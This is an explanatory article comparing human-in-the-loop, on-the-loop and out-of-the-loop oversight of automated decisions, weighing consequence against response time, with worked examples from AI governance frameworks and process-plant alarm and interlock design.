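# Levels of human oversight of automated decisions, by consequence and response time

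## What in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop mean

An automated decision is one that a machine makes and carries out using rules or a statistical model, such as when a bank's software refuses a loan, a car brakes by itself or a control system closes a valve. Human oversight is whatever role people keep in such a decision. Engineers, regulators and researchers commonly sort oversight into three arrangements, named for where a person stands in relation to the "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts.

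A person is *in the loop* when the decision cannot take effect until that person acts, for example by approving it. A person is *on the loop* when the decision takes effect by default but someone watching can stop or change it first. People are *out of the loop* when nobody can act before the decision takes effect, so they can only set limits beforehand or review the result afterwards. Software updates on an office computer come in all three forms. One computer installs nothing until the user clicks "install". Another shows a notice that it will restart in ten minutes, with a button to postpone the restart. A third installs the update overnight, and the user finds out in the morning.

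The choice of oversight level matters most where an error does serious harm. Many AI governance frameworks recommend more human involvement as the stakes rise. But when time is short, process safety engineers, who protect refineries and chemical plants against fires, explosions and toxic releases, assign the response to an automatic system rather than the operator, however high the stakes. Whether these approaches conflict depends on what a person can do in the time available.

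### Gates and switches

"In the loop" and "on the loop" are imprecise terms. People apply "human in the loop" both to someone who labels training examples for a learning system and to a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) cite this confusion and propose to resolve it by asking what the person's action causes. The terms have long been used in the debate over autonomous weapons, and Baum and Laux want definitions that work for AI systems generally.

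By their definition, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override the result. If everyone goes to lunch, an on-the-loop process still produces decisions, while an in-the-loop process produces none until they return. Someone whose signature is mandatory is therefore in the loop, even if signing has become routine, and a supervisor who can only override decisions is on the loop, however closely they watch.

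*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated in 2000. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". From level 7 upward it acts without waiting for approval or a veto, and the levels differ only in whether it informs the person: always at level 7, on request at level 8, if the computer decides to at level 9, and never at level 10.

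Baum and Laux point out that the move from level 5 to level 6 is a change of kind, although the numbering makes it look no bigger than the move from 4 to 5. At level 5 the system needs a person's approval to act, whereas at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action. In the terms defined above, levels 1 to 5 keep the person in the loop, level 6 puts the person on the loop, and levels 7 to 10 leave the person out of the loop.

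The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman also criticised the scale in a 2020 paper, objecting that a single line from manual to automatic only describes cases where more automation has to mean less human control. Parasuraman and his colleagues had already split the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), so that a system could automate one stage heavily and another lightly. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected".

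A product's labels can obscure whether it requires a person's approval or only allows a veto. HiveMQ, which sells software for moving data between industrial machines, lets its customers require an agent, a program that acts on its own, to ask for a human response before it takes an action. According to the product documentation, *Set Human Oversight*, the agent waits five minutes for an answer. If none comes, the default setting is "Continue" and the agent proceeds. The person at the screen has only a chance to veto the action, but could easily think the agent needs approval. Under two other settings, "Skip" and "Reject", the agent drops the action if no one answers in time, so the same request does require approval.

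Unlike Baum and Laux, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses ideas from the theory of computation to classify oversight by how much of the outcome a person's answer can determine. If the person can only halt the machine or let it finish, the paper calls this "trivial monitoring" and classes it as a form of on-the-loop oversight. One example is a route planner that shows the driver a single route to accept or reject. Baum and Laux would call that a gate, provided the planner waits for the answer. Their test is more useful for questions of timing, since it determines what happens when the person is late. But Chiodo and colleagues have a point about the person's power, since someone who can only accept or reject a bad decision has no way to correct it.

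Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop also depends on the decision in question. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, which puts the driver in the loop. The same car picks its own way around traffic unless the driver overrides it, which puts the driver on the loop. In an emergency, it brakes too fast for the driver to correct. People can still influence the braking by adjusting its sensitivity or trigger distance in advance, perhaps within legal limits.

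Here their usage and the one above part ways. They distinguish three kinds of corrective oversight by when it happens:

- real-time oversight, in which a person monitors the system and can intervene at once;
- after-the-fact oversight, in which a person reads daily logs or weekly audits and changes how the system will behave in future;
- advance oversight, in which a person fixes the constraints before the system operates and revises them in the light of experience.

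They count all three as on the loop because in each case the person stands outside the process and corrects it, but they acknowledge that only the real-time kind can change the decision at hand. That difference matters most to someone the decision is about to harm, so from here on "on the loop" means only real-time intervention. "Out of the loop" also includes after-the-fact review and *limits set in advance*, which are bounds that people fix before a system runs and that the system then enforces automatically.

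"Real-time" intervention can be slow, as long as it can come before the decision takes effect. For example, if a shop's software proposes refunds in the evening and releases them at nine the next morning, a manager who can cancel any of them at eight is on the loop.

People who are out of the loop can still have control over a system. Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may stay workable for AI agents when real-time correction does not, because the agents' actions may be too fast, opaque and numerous for anyone to follow. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) recommend combining several layers of oversight: people who can override single outputs, people who watch the overall pattern and retrain or redesign the system, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. Use of the terms may yet become more consistent. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-3,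 provides terminology for human oversight across sectors, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

### Consequence and time

Which arrangement fits a decision depends partly on its *consequence*, the harm that an error does. This includes how badly the error hurts each person, how many people it reaches, and whether anyone can undo it. The number of people matters separately because software repeats its mistakes and because some harm appears only in the aggregate. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020), a guide for companies from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, describes a stock recommendation algorithm that leads many investors to make similar trades at once and so makes the whole market more volatile. Each recommendation might look harmless to a reviewer who saw it alone.

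The other is *time*, and a number of seconds means little by itself. Thirty seconds is plenty for cancelling a text message and hopeless for checking a contract. What counts is a comparison of two durations. The *time available* runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the point after which nothing can prevent the harm (the process industries have their own measure of it, process safety time). The *response time* is what a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act, plus the time the action needs to work. Oversight in real time is possible only if

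notice + understand + decide + act + delay of the action + margin ≤ time available.

Gaube and colleagues describe the overseer's work as a similar sequence of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and note that the interval between a warning cue and the failure limits what an overseer can do. People most easily forget the delay in the action itself. A stop button has no effect until its signal reaches the machine and the machine responds.

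In a hypothetical case, a company's payment software displays a message on a clerk's screen before each large transfer, then sends the money after 60 seconds unless the clerk cancels. One transfer names the wrong account, and the company will not get the money back once it is sent.

| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk, busy with something else, notices the message | 15 | 15 |
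| The clerk opens the invoice and compares account numbers | 30 | 45 |
| The clerk concludes that the transfer is wrong | 10 | 55 |
| The clerk presses "cancel" and confirms | 5 | 60 |
| The cancellation reaches the bank | 10 | 70 |

The clerk's response takes 70 seconds and the cancellation window is 60, so the money leaves ten seconds before the cancellation arrives. This happens even though the clerk has made no mistake. The company's organisation chart places the clerk on the loop, but this decision is out-of-the-loop because no one can stop the payment in time.

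Lengthening the window to 75 seconds would be enough by this calculation but would still be a poor design, because the figures describe a typical response. A clerk on the telephone may need a minute to notice the message. The window needs enough margin for slow cases, which are often the unfamiliar ones where a check is most useful.

The company could also turn the veto into an approval, so that a late clerk delays the payment instead of letting it through. This works because an unpaid invoice can wait, but it would not work for emergency braking, where delay causes harm. An approval gate must pass the same time comparison as a veto unless the system has a *safe state*, a condition it can enter and hold without causing harm. Or the company could set a limit in advance, for instance by blocking transfers above a certain sum to accounts it has never paid. This needs no response from the clerk,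 but someone must have foreseen the type of error.

Consequence and response time partly depend on each other. If the receiving bank returned mistaken payments on request for 24 hours, a payment would become irreversible after a day instead of a minute, and the clerk would have ample time even with the same veto window. Making an action reversible is often an easier way to gain time than getting people to respond faster.

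Two well-known weaknesses make response times worse in practice than on paper. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) traces it to excessive trust in the technology. Loss of attention is the decline in alertness of someone who watches a system that seldom requires action. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design requirements, warns that users cannot stay aware of a system's state passively, and that less active involvement may slow their responses in an emergency.

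Automation bias is mainly a problem at gates, where people can start approving decisions automatically. Loss of attention has a greater effect on people on the loop, who must first notice that something is wrong. In the payment example, it would increase the figure in the first line of the table. A manager who timed the clerk in a drill would miss this increase because the clerk would be expecting a message.

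### Matching oversight to risk

Governance frameworks for AI generally choose the level of oversight by assessing risk. The European Commission's expert group on AI published influential ethics guidelines in 2019. According to the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the guidelines recommend in-the-loop, on-the-loop and "in-command" approaches as different degrees of oversight. They define in-the-loop oversight as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, and add that in many cases this is neither possible nor necessarily desirable. This definition doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a veto that someone could use in every cycle would seem to qualify. The caveat that intervention is not always possible leaves room for decisions that are too fast for people, but the definitions provide no way to identify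 those decisions.

Companies using the Singapore framework place each use of AI in one of four cells in a matrix, according to the severity and probability of harm. The cells don't prescribe a level of oversight, but the framework includes a worked example. An online shop that wants to recommend food products automatically needs no human intervention, because the customer still decides whether to buy and a bad recommendation therefore does little harm. Suade Labs, whose software prepares regulatory reports for banks, kept people in the loop because a wrong result could put its clients in breach of regulation at significant cost, and interpreting the results takes expert knowledge. DBS Bank also considered the matrix, Computer Weekly reported, and chose to have people supervise a model that checks for money laundering without approving each decision.

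The PDPC does mention speed in a footnote, which lists factors besides severity and probability that companies may find relevant. These include whether anyone can reverse the harm and whether it is feasible for a person to take part at all. According to the footnote, a human in the loop would be unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. Because both can do great harm, the matrix alone would point towards more human involvement. For safety-critical systems, the main text advises companies to let a person assume control, with enough information to make meaningful decisions, or to provide for a safe shutdown where human control is impossible. The framework gives no method for determining whether human control is possible.

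A more recent proposal, Kandikatla and Radeljić's *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), does not consider response time. It rates a system by how much weight its output carries in the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Seriousness depends on the severity and probability of harm and the chance of detecting the error before it causes harm. At the highest combined risk, the system may only advise, and a person keeps authority over the decision. At medium to medium-high risk, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. At low to medium risk, the system runs on its own under supervision. On these scales, a model that decides on bank loans is high risk, and one that schedules clinic appointments is low to medium risk.

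These results are sensible for loans and appointments, which can wait. Kandikatla and Radeljić then apply the same rule to autonomous vehicles and conclude that safety-critical manoeuvres such as collision avoidance require human confirmation or strict human command. If the driver took two seconds to confirm, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover about 28 metres before it began to brake. Baum and Laux use nearly the same example, emergency braking, to show where a person cannot usefully intervene in real time. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that human review causes delay and may hinder swift decisions in medical emergencies. They answer that oversight should be proportionate to risk, but a more dangerous emergency does not give the reviewer more time.

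Some authors do include speed. Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, concludes that people can be left out of the loop when decisions are quick, standardised and frequent, arise in a well-defined context, and do little damage when they go wrong. Complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and significant ethical issues call for a person in or on the loop. This works well for fast decisions with low stakes and complex ones with high stakes, but it leaves open what to do when a decision is both fast and high-stakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a study of AI in software security, lists five criteria for how much autonomy to allow: time-criticality, consequence, reversibility, how easily one can verify the result, and exposure to attackers. A simple way to measure time-criticality is to take the two times compared above and divide the time available by the response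 time. When the ratio is below one, the person cannot finish in time. The payment clerk's ratio is 60 divided by 70, or about 0.86.

Aviation researchers had treated response time as a deciding factor much earlier. Inagaki compared human and automatic control in a 1999 model, which Parasuraman and Byrne describe in a 2002 textbook chapter from Taylor & Francis. The example is an engine failure during take-off, just before the aircraft reaches V1, the speed beyond which the crew can no longer safely abandon the take-off. The pilots have only a brief time to correct the situation. Inagaki's model gives control to the automation when a person cannot respond effectively in that time. The high stakes are not a reason to keep the pilot in charge in that case, because a pilot who responds too late cannot prevent the harm.

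It is an open question whether high stakes call for more human involvement or for less reliance on it. The argument for more involvement is that people can recognise situations the designers never imagined, weigh values that nobody wrote into the software, and answer for the result. The argument for less reliance is that people are slow to notice problems, tend to trust the machine, and perform worst as a safeguard after long, uneventful hours. Gaube and colleagues add that badly designed oversight can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving that person the means to prevent it.

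Much of the disagreement between AI governance and process safety would disappear if specialists in each field confined themselves to the decisions they know best, which are loans and diagnoses for AI governance and runaway reactions for process safety. Some would remain, because an automatic response can also be wrong, and an unnecessary shutdown or emergency stop may injure people. Some systems also have no safe state to fall back on, and a person who has enough time to respond on average may not have it when several things go wrong at once.

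## A plant alarm: giving the response to an operator or to automation

Engineers who design refineries and chemical plants decide whether an operator or automation will respond to each fault, usually before the plant starts running. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) calculates how long operators would have to respond to faults in a plant designed to make para-xylene, a raw material for polyester. One of these faults is an overheating compressor. Gas passes through a refrigerant-cooled condenser before it reaches the compressor, and normally leaves the compressor at 62°C. If the refrigerant valve closes, the gas gets hotter, and the compressor is designed for no more than 120°C.

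An operator could notice the rising temperature and reopen the valve, or the engineers could install an *interlock*, which automatically brings equipment to a safe state, in this case perhaps by stopping the compressor. An alarm with no interlock puts the operator in the loop, but waiting for the operator is not safe here because the temperature keeps rising. An interlock alone leaves the operator out of the loop. If a plant has both and the alarm sounds first, the operator is on the loop and can prevent the shutdown by correcting the fault in time.

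### What counts as an alarm

Computer control systems let engineers add alarms at almost no cost, and many plants have ended up with more than their operators can use. The industry's standards therefore restrict what engineers may call an alarm. The best known is ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The international standard IEC 62682 is based on it, and the second edition, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), incorporates ISA's 2016 changes. The oldest of the three is EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999. Its fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024).

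Under ISA-18.2, an alarm is an audible or visible signal that tells the operator about a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". The City of Tulsa's *Alarm Standards* (2022), which apply ISA-18.2 to the Oklahoma city's water and sewer systems, explain each part of this definition. The signal must reach the operator, so a limit that only triggers a log entry is not an alarm, and neither is a message meant for a maintenance technician. It must also report a problem, so a signal that a pump has stopped on schedule doesn't qualify. Finally, the operator must have a way to respond, such as starting a backup pump or sending a colleague to close a valve. Acknowledging the alarm doesn't count as a response because it doesn't correct the problem.

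Signals that fail this test have other names. In Tulsa, an *alert* is a notice of an abnormal condition that the operator should know about but need not act on, and a *prompt* is a request for a routine action such as taking a sample. EEMUA's guide also distinguishes alerts, events and prompts from alarms. IEC 62682 describes the main function of an alarm system as notifying operators of abnormal conditions and supporting their response, so a signal with no operator response does not belong in one.

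A team of engineers and operators reviews each proposed alarm, a step the industry calls rationalisation. Tulsa's team asks whether the signal indicates something abnormal, whether timely action would avoid a defined consequence, whether another alarm already covers the condition, and whether this one is the best indicator of the root cause. The hot-compressor alarm easily passes the first two tests. The last is harder, because a closed refrigerant valve stops the flow before the gas heats up. An alarm on the flow might give the operator a few more minutes.

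Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Alarm Management Guidance* (2014) defines alarms and interlocks in nearly the same words. Both exist to avert the same harms, including injury, equipment damage and environmental releases, but an alarm requires an operator to act, while an interlock has the control system act. By these definitions, the severity of the harm can't determine whether to use an alarm or an interlock.

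### Priority

Severity does help to determine an alarm's priority, which tells operators what to deal with first when several alarms sound together. EEMUA defines priority as the ranking of alarms by severity and response time. The matrix in its guide combines a hazard index with the "time to consequence". Tulsa's matrix works in the same way:

| Time to respond | Minor consequence | Major consequence | Severe consequence |
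|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate: under 15 minutes | Medium | High | Critical |
| Rapid: within a shift | Low | Medium | High |
| Prompt: longer than a shift | Low | Low | Medium |
| Not urgent: longer than a day | Reconsider the alarm | Reconsider the alarm | Reconsider the alarm |

The team rates the consequence of doing nothing, or of doing the wrong thing, in four areas and uses the worst rating. For personnel safety, a severe consequence is a death or a permanently disabling injury, and a major one is a severe injury. For equipment, the boundaries between ratings are $10,000 and $50,000 of damage. The team doesn't create an alarm if there is no consequence in any area. Tulsa aims for fewer than 1% of the alarms that sound to be critical and about 80% to be low priority, because operators can't use the ranking to choose between alarms if most are at the top.

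Suppose that an overheated compressor could kill someone. The alarm gets high priority if the operator has 20 minutes to respond, which puts it in the "rapid" row, and critical priority if the operator has 10. This ranks competing alarms sensibly, but the top row has no lower limit. An alarm that leaves 14 minutes and one that leaves 14 seconds are both critical, although nobody could do much about the second. No cell in the matrix specifies an interlock instead. Tulsa addresses this with a separate design principle that every alarm should leave the operator adequate time to analyse the situation and respond, but the principle doesn't specify a number of minutes.

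### The Los Alamos thresholds

LANL does give numbers. Its engineers first issued the guidance in 2003 and have made only administrative changes since. They classify a condition by how quickly it goes from normal to abnormal:

- If the change takes more than 30 minutes, operators should detect it during their normal surveillance, and the control system can present it as information without sounding a horn.
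- If it takes less than 5 minutes, engineers should consider an interlock.
- If it takes less than 2 minutes, they should require one.

Under the LANL guidance, alarms are mainly for changes that take between 5 and 30 minutes. According to LANL, an operator usually needs at least five minutes to recognise an abnormal condition and act. LANL presents these figures as rules of thumb and cites no measurements for them.

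Under a stricter rule elsewhere in the guidance, an interlock or another automatic response should replace any alarm that requires the operator to act within five minutes. The thresholds in the list measure how fast a condition leaves its normal range, while this rule measures how long the operator has to act once the alarm condition exists. For example, the pressure in a very strong vessel might leave its normal range within a minute but take another hour to become dangerous. Under the list, the vessel would need an interlock, but under the stricter rule an alarm would be enough. The time available after the alarm is the better measure of whether a person can prevent harm.

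### Process safety time

Process safety time, the process industries' measure of the time available, has more than one definition. IEC 61511, the standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, starts the clock when something fails and stops it when the hazardous event would occur if the safety system did not act. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a white paper from a safety consultancy, also starts the clock at the initiating event. Akintoye and Harrow cite the IEC 61511 definition, but in their own calculations they start the clock at the alarm setting:

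process safety time = (danger limit − alarm setting) ÷ rate of change

For example, if a tank's alarm sounds at 80% full and the level rises by 2% of capacity a minute, the process safety time is the 10 minutes before the tank overflows.

Engineers often don't know the exact point at which equipment will fail, so Akintoye and Harrow use its design limit as the danger limit. This is cautious, since equipment generally survives slightly beyond its limit. The formula also assumes a constant rate of change, which many processes don't have, so they used it for a first estimate and then checked the result with a dynamic simulation, a computer model that calculates how temperatures, pressures and levels change over time.

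The researchers simulated three faults in and around the plant's xylene recovery column, a tall vessel that separates a mixture of hydrocarbons by boiling. The table gives pressures relative to atmospheric pressure, and levels as percentages of the volume at the base of the column.

| What goes wrong | Simulated cause | Normal | Alarm | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The compressor overheats | The refrigerant valve closes | 62°C | 80°C | 120°C |
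| Pressure builds up in the column | The valve in the overhead line closes | 0.6 bar | 0.9 bar | 5.3 bar |
| The base of the column runs nearly dry | The feed stops, and a faulty level sensor leaves the outlet valve fully open | 33% | 20% | 5% |

According to Akintoye and Harrow, the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191 recommends that an operator should have at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to an alarm that counts as a *protection layer*, a safeguard that can stop an accident sequence independently of the others. The process safety time was well below this minimum in all three scenarios, so they concluded that none of the three alarms would be effective as a protection layer.

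These results apply to one design, and the simulated faults were severe. If the refrigerant valve closed only partly, for instance, the compressor would probably heat up more slowly. But a safety layer has to work in the severe cases too. Akintoye and Harrow did not conclude that the plant should do without the alarms, and they gave each one a priority. An operator who happens to be looking at the right screen may still correct the fault before an automatic system has to act, but the designers can't rely on that when they calculate how safe the plant is.

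### One alarm under several rules

How strict these rules are becomes clearer with a slower fault. Suppose that the compressor's temperature rises by a steady 2°C a minute. The process safety time, counted from the alarm setting, is then

(120 − 80) ÷ 2 = 20 minutes.

The heating rate is an assumption. In Akintoye and Harrow's simulation the time was well under 20 minutes, so their compressor must have heated up faster on average. Under the IEC 61511 definition, the time would be measured from the failure, when the gas was still at 62°C, and would be 29 minutes. An operator who is waiting for the alarm cannot use the additional nine minutes.

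The 20 minutes, measured from the alarm, is at the lower end of the EEMUA range. A designer who reads "20 to 30 minutes" as "at least 20" can count the alarm as a safety layer, but one who wants 30 minutes can't. The exida white paper requires *more* than 20 minutes before it credits the operator with a normal response, so the alarm narrowly fails. It also mentions a company that excludes an alarm only if the process safety time is less than 10 minutes, a policy under which this alarm easily qualifies.

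It also passes the Los Alamos rules. The temperature takes nine minutes to go from normal to the alarm setting, which is too slow to suggest an interlock and too fast for routine surveillance. The operator then has 20 minutes to act, four times what the stricter rule requires.

*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives the most detailed criteria. An IPL is an independent protection layer. Bridges, Dowell and Massello work for a process safety consultancy and think that many companies are too reluctant to rely on operators. They want the operator to finish within a "maximum allowable response time" of at most half the process safety time, so 10 minutes here. The remaining time allows for a slow response or a delay before the process reacts to the correction. The allowable time must be more than 5 minutes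 if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than 10 if someone has to go out into the plant. The alarm therefore passes if the operator can reopen the refrigerant valve from the control room, but fails if someone has to walk to the valve, since the allowable time would then have to be more than 10 minutes.

| Rule | Time compared | Verdict on the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA minimum of 20 to 30 minutes, as Akintoye and Harrow cite it | 20 minutes | Counts at 20, does not count at 30 |
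| exida: more than 20 minutes | 20 minutes | Does not count |
| Company policy that exida reports: at least 10 minutes | 20 minutes | Counts |
| LANL: consider an interlock if the change takes under 5 minutes | 9 minutes | An alarm is enough |
| LANL: replace the alarm if action is due within 5 minutes | 20 minutes | An alarm is enough |
| Bridges and colleagues: more than 5 minutes for a control room response | 10 minutes | Counts after further validation |
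| Bridges and colleagues: more than 10 minutes for a response in the plant | 10 minutes | Does not count |

The "further validation" applies whenever the operator has less than 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act. The company then has to show by calculation or drills that the response is reliable enough. A first check is to add up the time each step takes. Bridges and colleagues allow five minutes for the decision if the signal is unambiguous and the process is simple, and ten if the operator has to work out the cause in a complex unit. If the operator also needs one minute to notice the alarm and two to reopen the valve, the total is 8 minutes for a simple diagnosis and 13 for a complex one, so only the simple diagnosis fits in the time available.

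Their paper defines the limit inconsistently. In another passage, it defines the maximum allowable response time as the whole period from the alarm setting to the point of no return. In this example, that period could be close to 20 minutes, in which case both totals would fit and a response in the plant would also qualify. A company that adopts these criteria has to decide which definition to use, since the choice can change which responses qualify.

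The rules disagree partly because they serve different purposes. LANL's thresholds help engineers decide whether a condition should trigger an alarm or an interlock, while the EEMUA minimum and the criteria from Bridges and colleagues determine whether a safety calculation may rely on the operator. An alarm can be useful even if the response to it isn't reliable enough to include in that calculation. But the rules from EEMUA, exida, and Bridges and colleagues serve the same purpose and still give different answers for the same 20 minutes.

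Designers can also change how long the operator has to respond by moving the alarm setting. Tulsa advises leaving the operator adequate time before the consequence, but keeping the setting far enough from the normal range that ordinary fluctuations don't trigger the alarm. Lowering the compressor's alarm from 80°C to 70°C would add five minutes. The process safety time would be 25 minutes and half of it 12.5, so even a response in the plant would qualify. This would probably cause more false alarms, because the setting would be only 8°C above normal. To give the operator 30 minutes, the alarm would have to sound at 60°C, which is below the normal operating temperature, so no setting could satisfy the strict reading of the EEMUA range. A designer who held to that reading would have to slow the process down or rely on automation.

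### How much protection the plant needs

Process safety time shows whether an operator could respond, but not whether one operator would be enough. To judge that, engineers commonly use *layer of protection analysis*, which estimates how often an accident would happen with a given set of safeguards and compares the result with a target. Each safeguard has a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when needed.

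Suppose that the refrigerant valve fails once in ten years, and that an operator who hears the alarm fails to correct the problem one time in ten. The owner will accept the resulting accident no more than once in 10,000 years. With the operator as the only safeguard, the accident would happen

0.1 a year × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year,

or once in 100 years. That is 100 times too often, so automatic layers have to supply the missing factor of 100. One interlock that fails once in 100 demands would do it, or two independent devices that each fail one time in ten. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, describes this conversion of the remaining gap into a probability of failure that an automatic safety system could meet. Chambers, who works for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also points out that the same accident may have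 several initiating events. A plant has to allow for all of them, not only the valve.

The next table varies the target and the available time separately to show the effect of each. The valve still fails once in ten years in every row. The operator reduces the risk by a factor of ten, but only if there is enough time to respond.

| Accident acceptable once in | Enough time for the operator? | Factor left to automatic layers |
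|---|---|---|
| 100 years | Yes | None |
| 100 years | No | 10 |
| 10,000 years | Yes | 100 |
| 10,000 years | No | 1,000 |
| 100,000 years | Yes | 1,000 |
| 100,000 years | No | 10,000 |

The consequence of the accident sets the target, and so determines how much protection the plant needs. The time available to respond determines whether an operator can provide any of it. A worse accident requires more protection but doesn't make the operator more reliable, so process engineers add automatic layers, without necessarily removing the operator. In the fifth row, the operator still reduces the risk tenfold, as in the third, but the automatic layers have to reduce it by a factor ten times as large.

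LANL advises engineers to consider removing an interlock if the operator can correct the problem before the interlock acts. This would be reasonable in the first row of the table, where the operator alone is enough. But in the third row, it would leave the plant with an accident once in 100 years instead of once in 10,000, even though the operator has plenty of time.

The white paper from exida gives a fuller example, in which a plant loses its cooling water once every two years. The operator fails to respond correctly one time in five. The process design, a relief valve and the chance that escaping material doesn't ignite provide the rest of the protection. Multiplying the figures gives a fire about once in 48,000 years, or about once in 9,500 years without credit for the operator. If the owner's target were once in 10,000 years, the plant would need more safety equipment unless the operator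 was counted.

Multiplying the probabilities is only valid if the layers fail independently. Bridges and colleagues therefore do not allow a plant to count an operator as a layer if that operator's mistake started the sequence, since whatever caused the mistake, such as fatigue or a faulty instruction, may still be present. An alarm from the ordinary control system also can't count as a second layer if that control system is already the first. *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes such a case at a fuel terminal. The equipment that should have prevented an overfill depended on the ordinary control system, so it failed when the control system did.

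In the compressor example, suppose the fault that closes the refrigerant valve also disables the temperature alarm. The operator then no longer reduces the accident rate tenfold. With an interlock that fails once in 100 demands, an accident now happens once in 1,000 years, ten times as often as the owner will accept. A drill would not reveal the problem, because nothing about the operator has changed.

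### Whether to count the operator at all

The factor of ten for the operator is common but contested. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), a process safety congress presentation based on a survey of more than 200 safety practitioners, reported that some companies give alarms no credit while others allow a factor of up to 100. Stauffer's summary of the answers in *Industry Benchmark Survey on Alarms as Safeguards and Independent Protection Layers (IPLs)* reports that 10% took no credit for the operator's response, about 35% took a factor above 1 but below 10, and 43% took a factor of 10. For the compressor with a target of once in 10,000 years, the automatic layers would have to supply a factor of 1,000 at a company that gives no credit, but only 10 at one that allows a factor of 100.

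Companies that count an operator's response as protection have practical reasons. Bridges and colleagues argue that a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. According to exida, lost production during an oil refinery shutdown can easily exceed $1 million an hour. If the operator corrects a problem first, the automatic system doesn't have to act, so it needs to supply less protection. That makes it simpler and cheaper, and it needs less frequent testing.

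Automatic systems fail too. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a faulty sensor kept a tank's high-level alarm from reaching the operator. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but it also failed, and the tank overflowed, causing an explosion. Akintoye and Harrow use the accident to argue for better design of both alarms and automatic safeguards. It is poor evidence for choosing one over the other, because the operator never got the warning and we can learn little from it about how well people respond to alarms.

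Critical alarms tend to arrive during major upsets, when the operator is busiest. They may also arrive among many others, as happened at the Milford Haven refinery in 1994. In a review of the 100 largest plant accidents, cited by exida, operator failure was the second most common cause, after mechanical fatigue of equipment. The review can't give the rate at which operators fail, because a list of accidents leaves out every occasion on which an operator answered an alarm and prevented one.

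The abstract of *Using alarms as a layer of protection* (Stauffer and Clarke, 2015) says that the credit an alarm deserves as a protection layer depends on the time to respond, training, human factors, alarm system performance and hardware reliability. The white paper from exida sets strict conditions for similar factors. It puts an operator's failure rate at one in ten if there are ample signs of the problem, the operator has been trained in the response, more than 20 minutes are available, and someone is always monitoring the process, including during breaks. If a plant doesn't meet these conditions, the paper gives the operator no credit. If operators have also drilled the response until it is automatic, the failure rate falls to one in 100, but exida adds that process plants rarely achieve this.

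Bridges and colleagues have a way to estimate the failure rate for a particular plant. They start from an error rate of 0.0008 for a highly practised response under good conditions, then multiply it by factors for fatigue, stress, poor procedures and so on. "Barely adequate" time, about two-thirds of what the task normally takes, multiplies the rate by 10, and with inadequate time failure is certain. Another factor depends on how often each operator practises the response in a year, counting both drills and real alarms:

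practice factor = (250 ÷ practices per year)^0.6 + 0.4 × (practices per year ÷ 1,000)²

An operator who practises once a year has a practice factor of about 27. If everything else is normal, the estimated failure rate is 0.0008 × 27, or about 2%, well within the one in ten that the safety calculation assumes. If time is barely adequate, the rate rises to 22%, and the method gives no credit for the operator's response. Monthly practice lowers that rate to about 5%, which is acceptable. The exact figures are not very reliable, because they depend on an analyst's judgement of the conditions and on multipliers that the consultancy adapted from a nuclear industry method. The estimate still shows how much a shortage of time can matter, and that practice can only compensate if the response is physically possible in the time available.

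The best evidence that operators can respond to critical alarms in time comes from Bridges and colleagues, who report drills at three companies in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. In each drill, a supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card describing a critical alarm and timed the response. The companies tested 12 different responses in 98 drills, and no operator failed. Average times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, and every average was less than half the time allowed.

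However, the drills did not test whether operators would detect the problem. *Plug the Holes in the Swiss Cheese Model* (Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar, 2017) divides an operator's response into detecting, diagnosing and correcting a problem, and an operator can fail at any of these steps. Someone who has just received a card has already detected the problem. Bridges and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a real emergency is more stressful than a drill. They suggest doubling the observed error rate to allow for stress, but this makes no difference if nobody failed in the drills.

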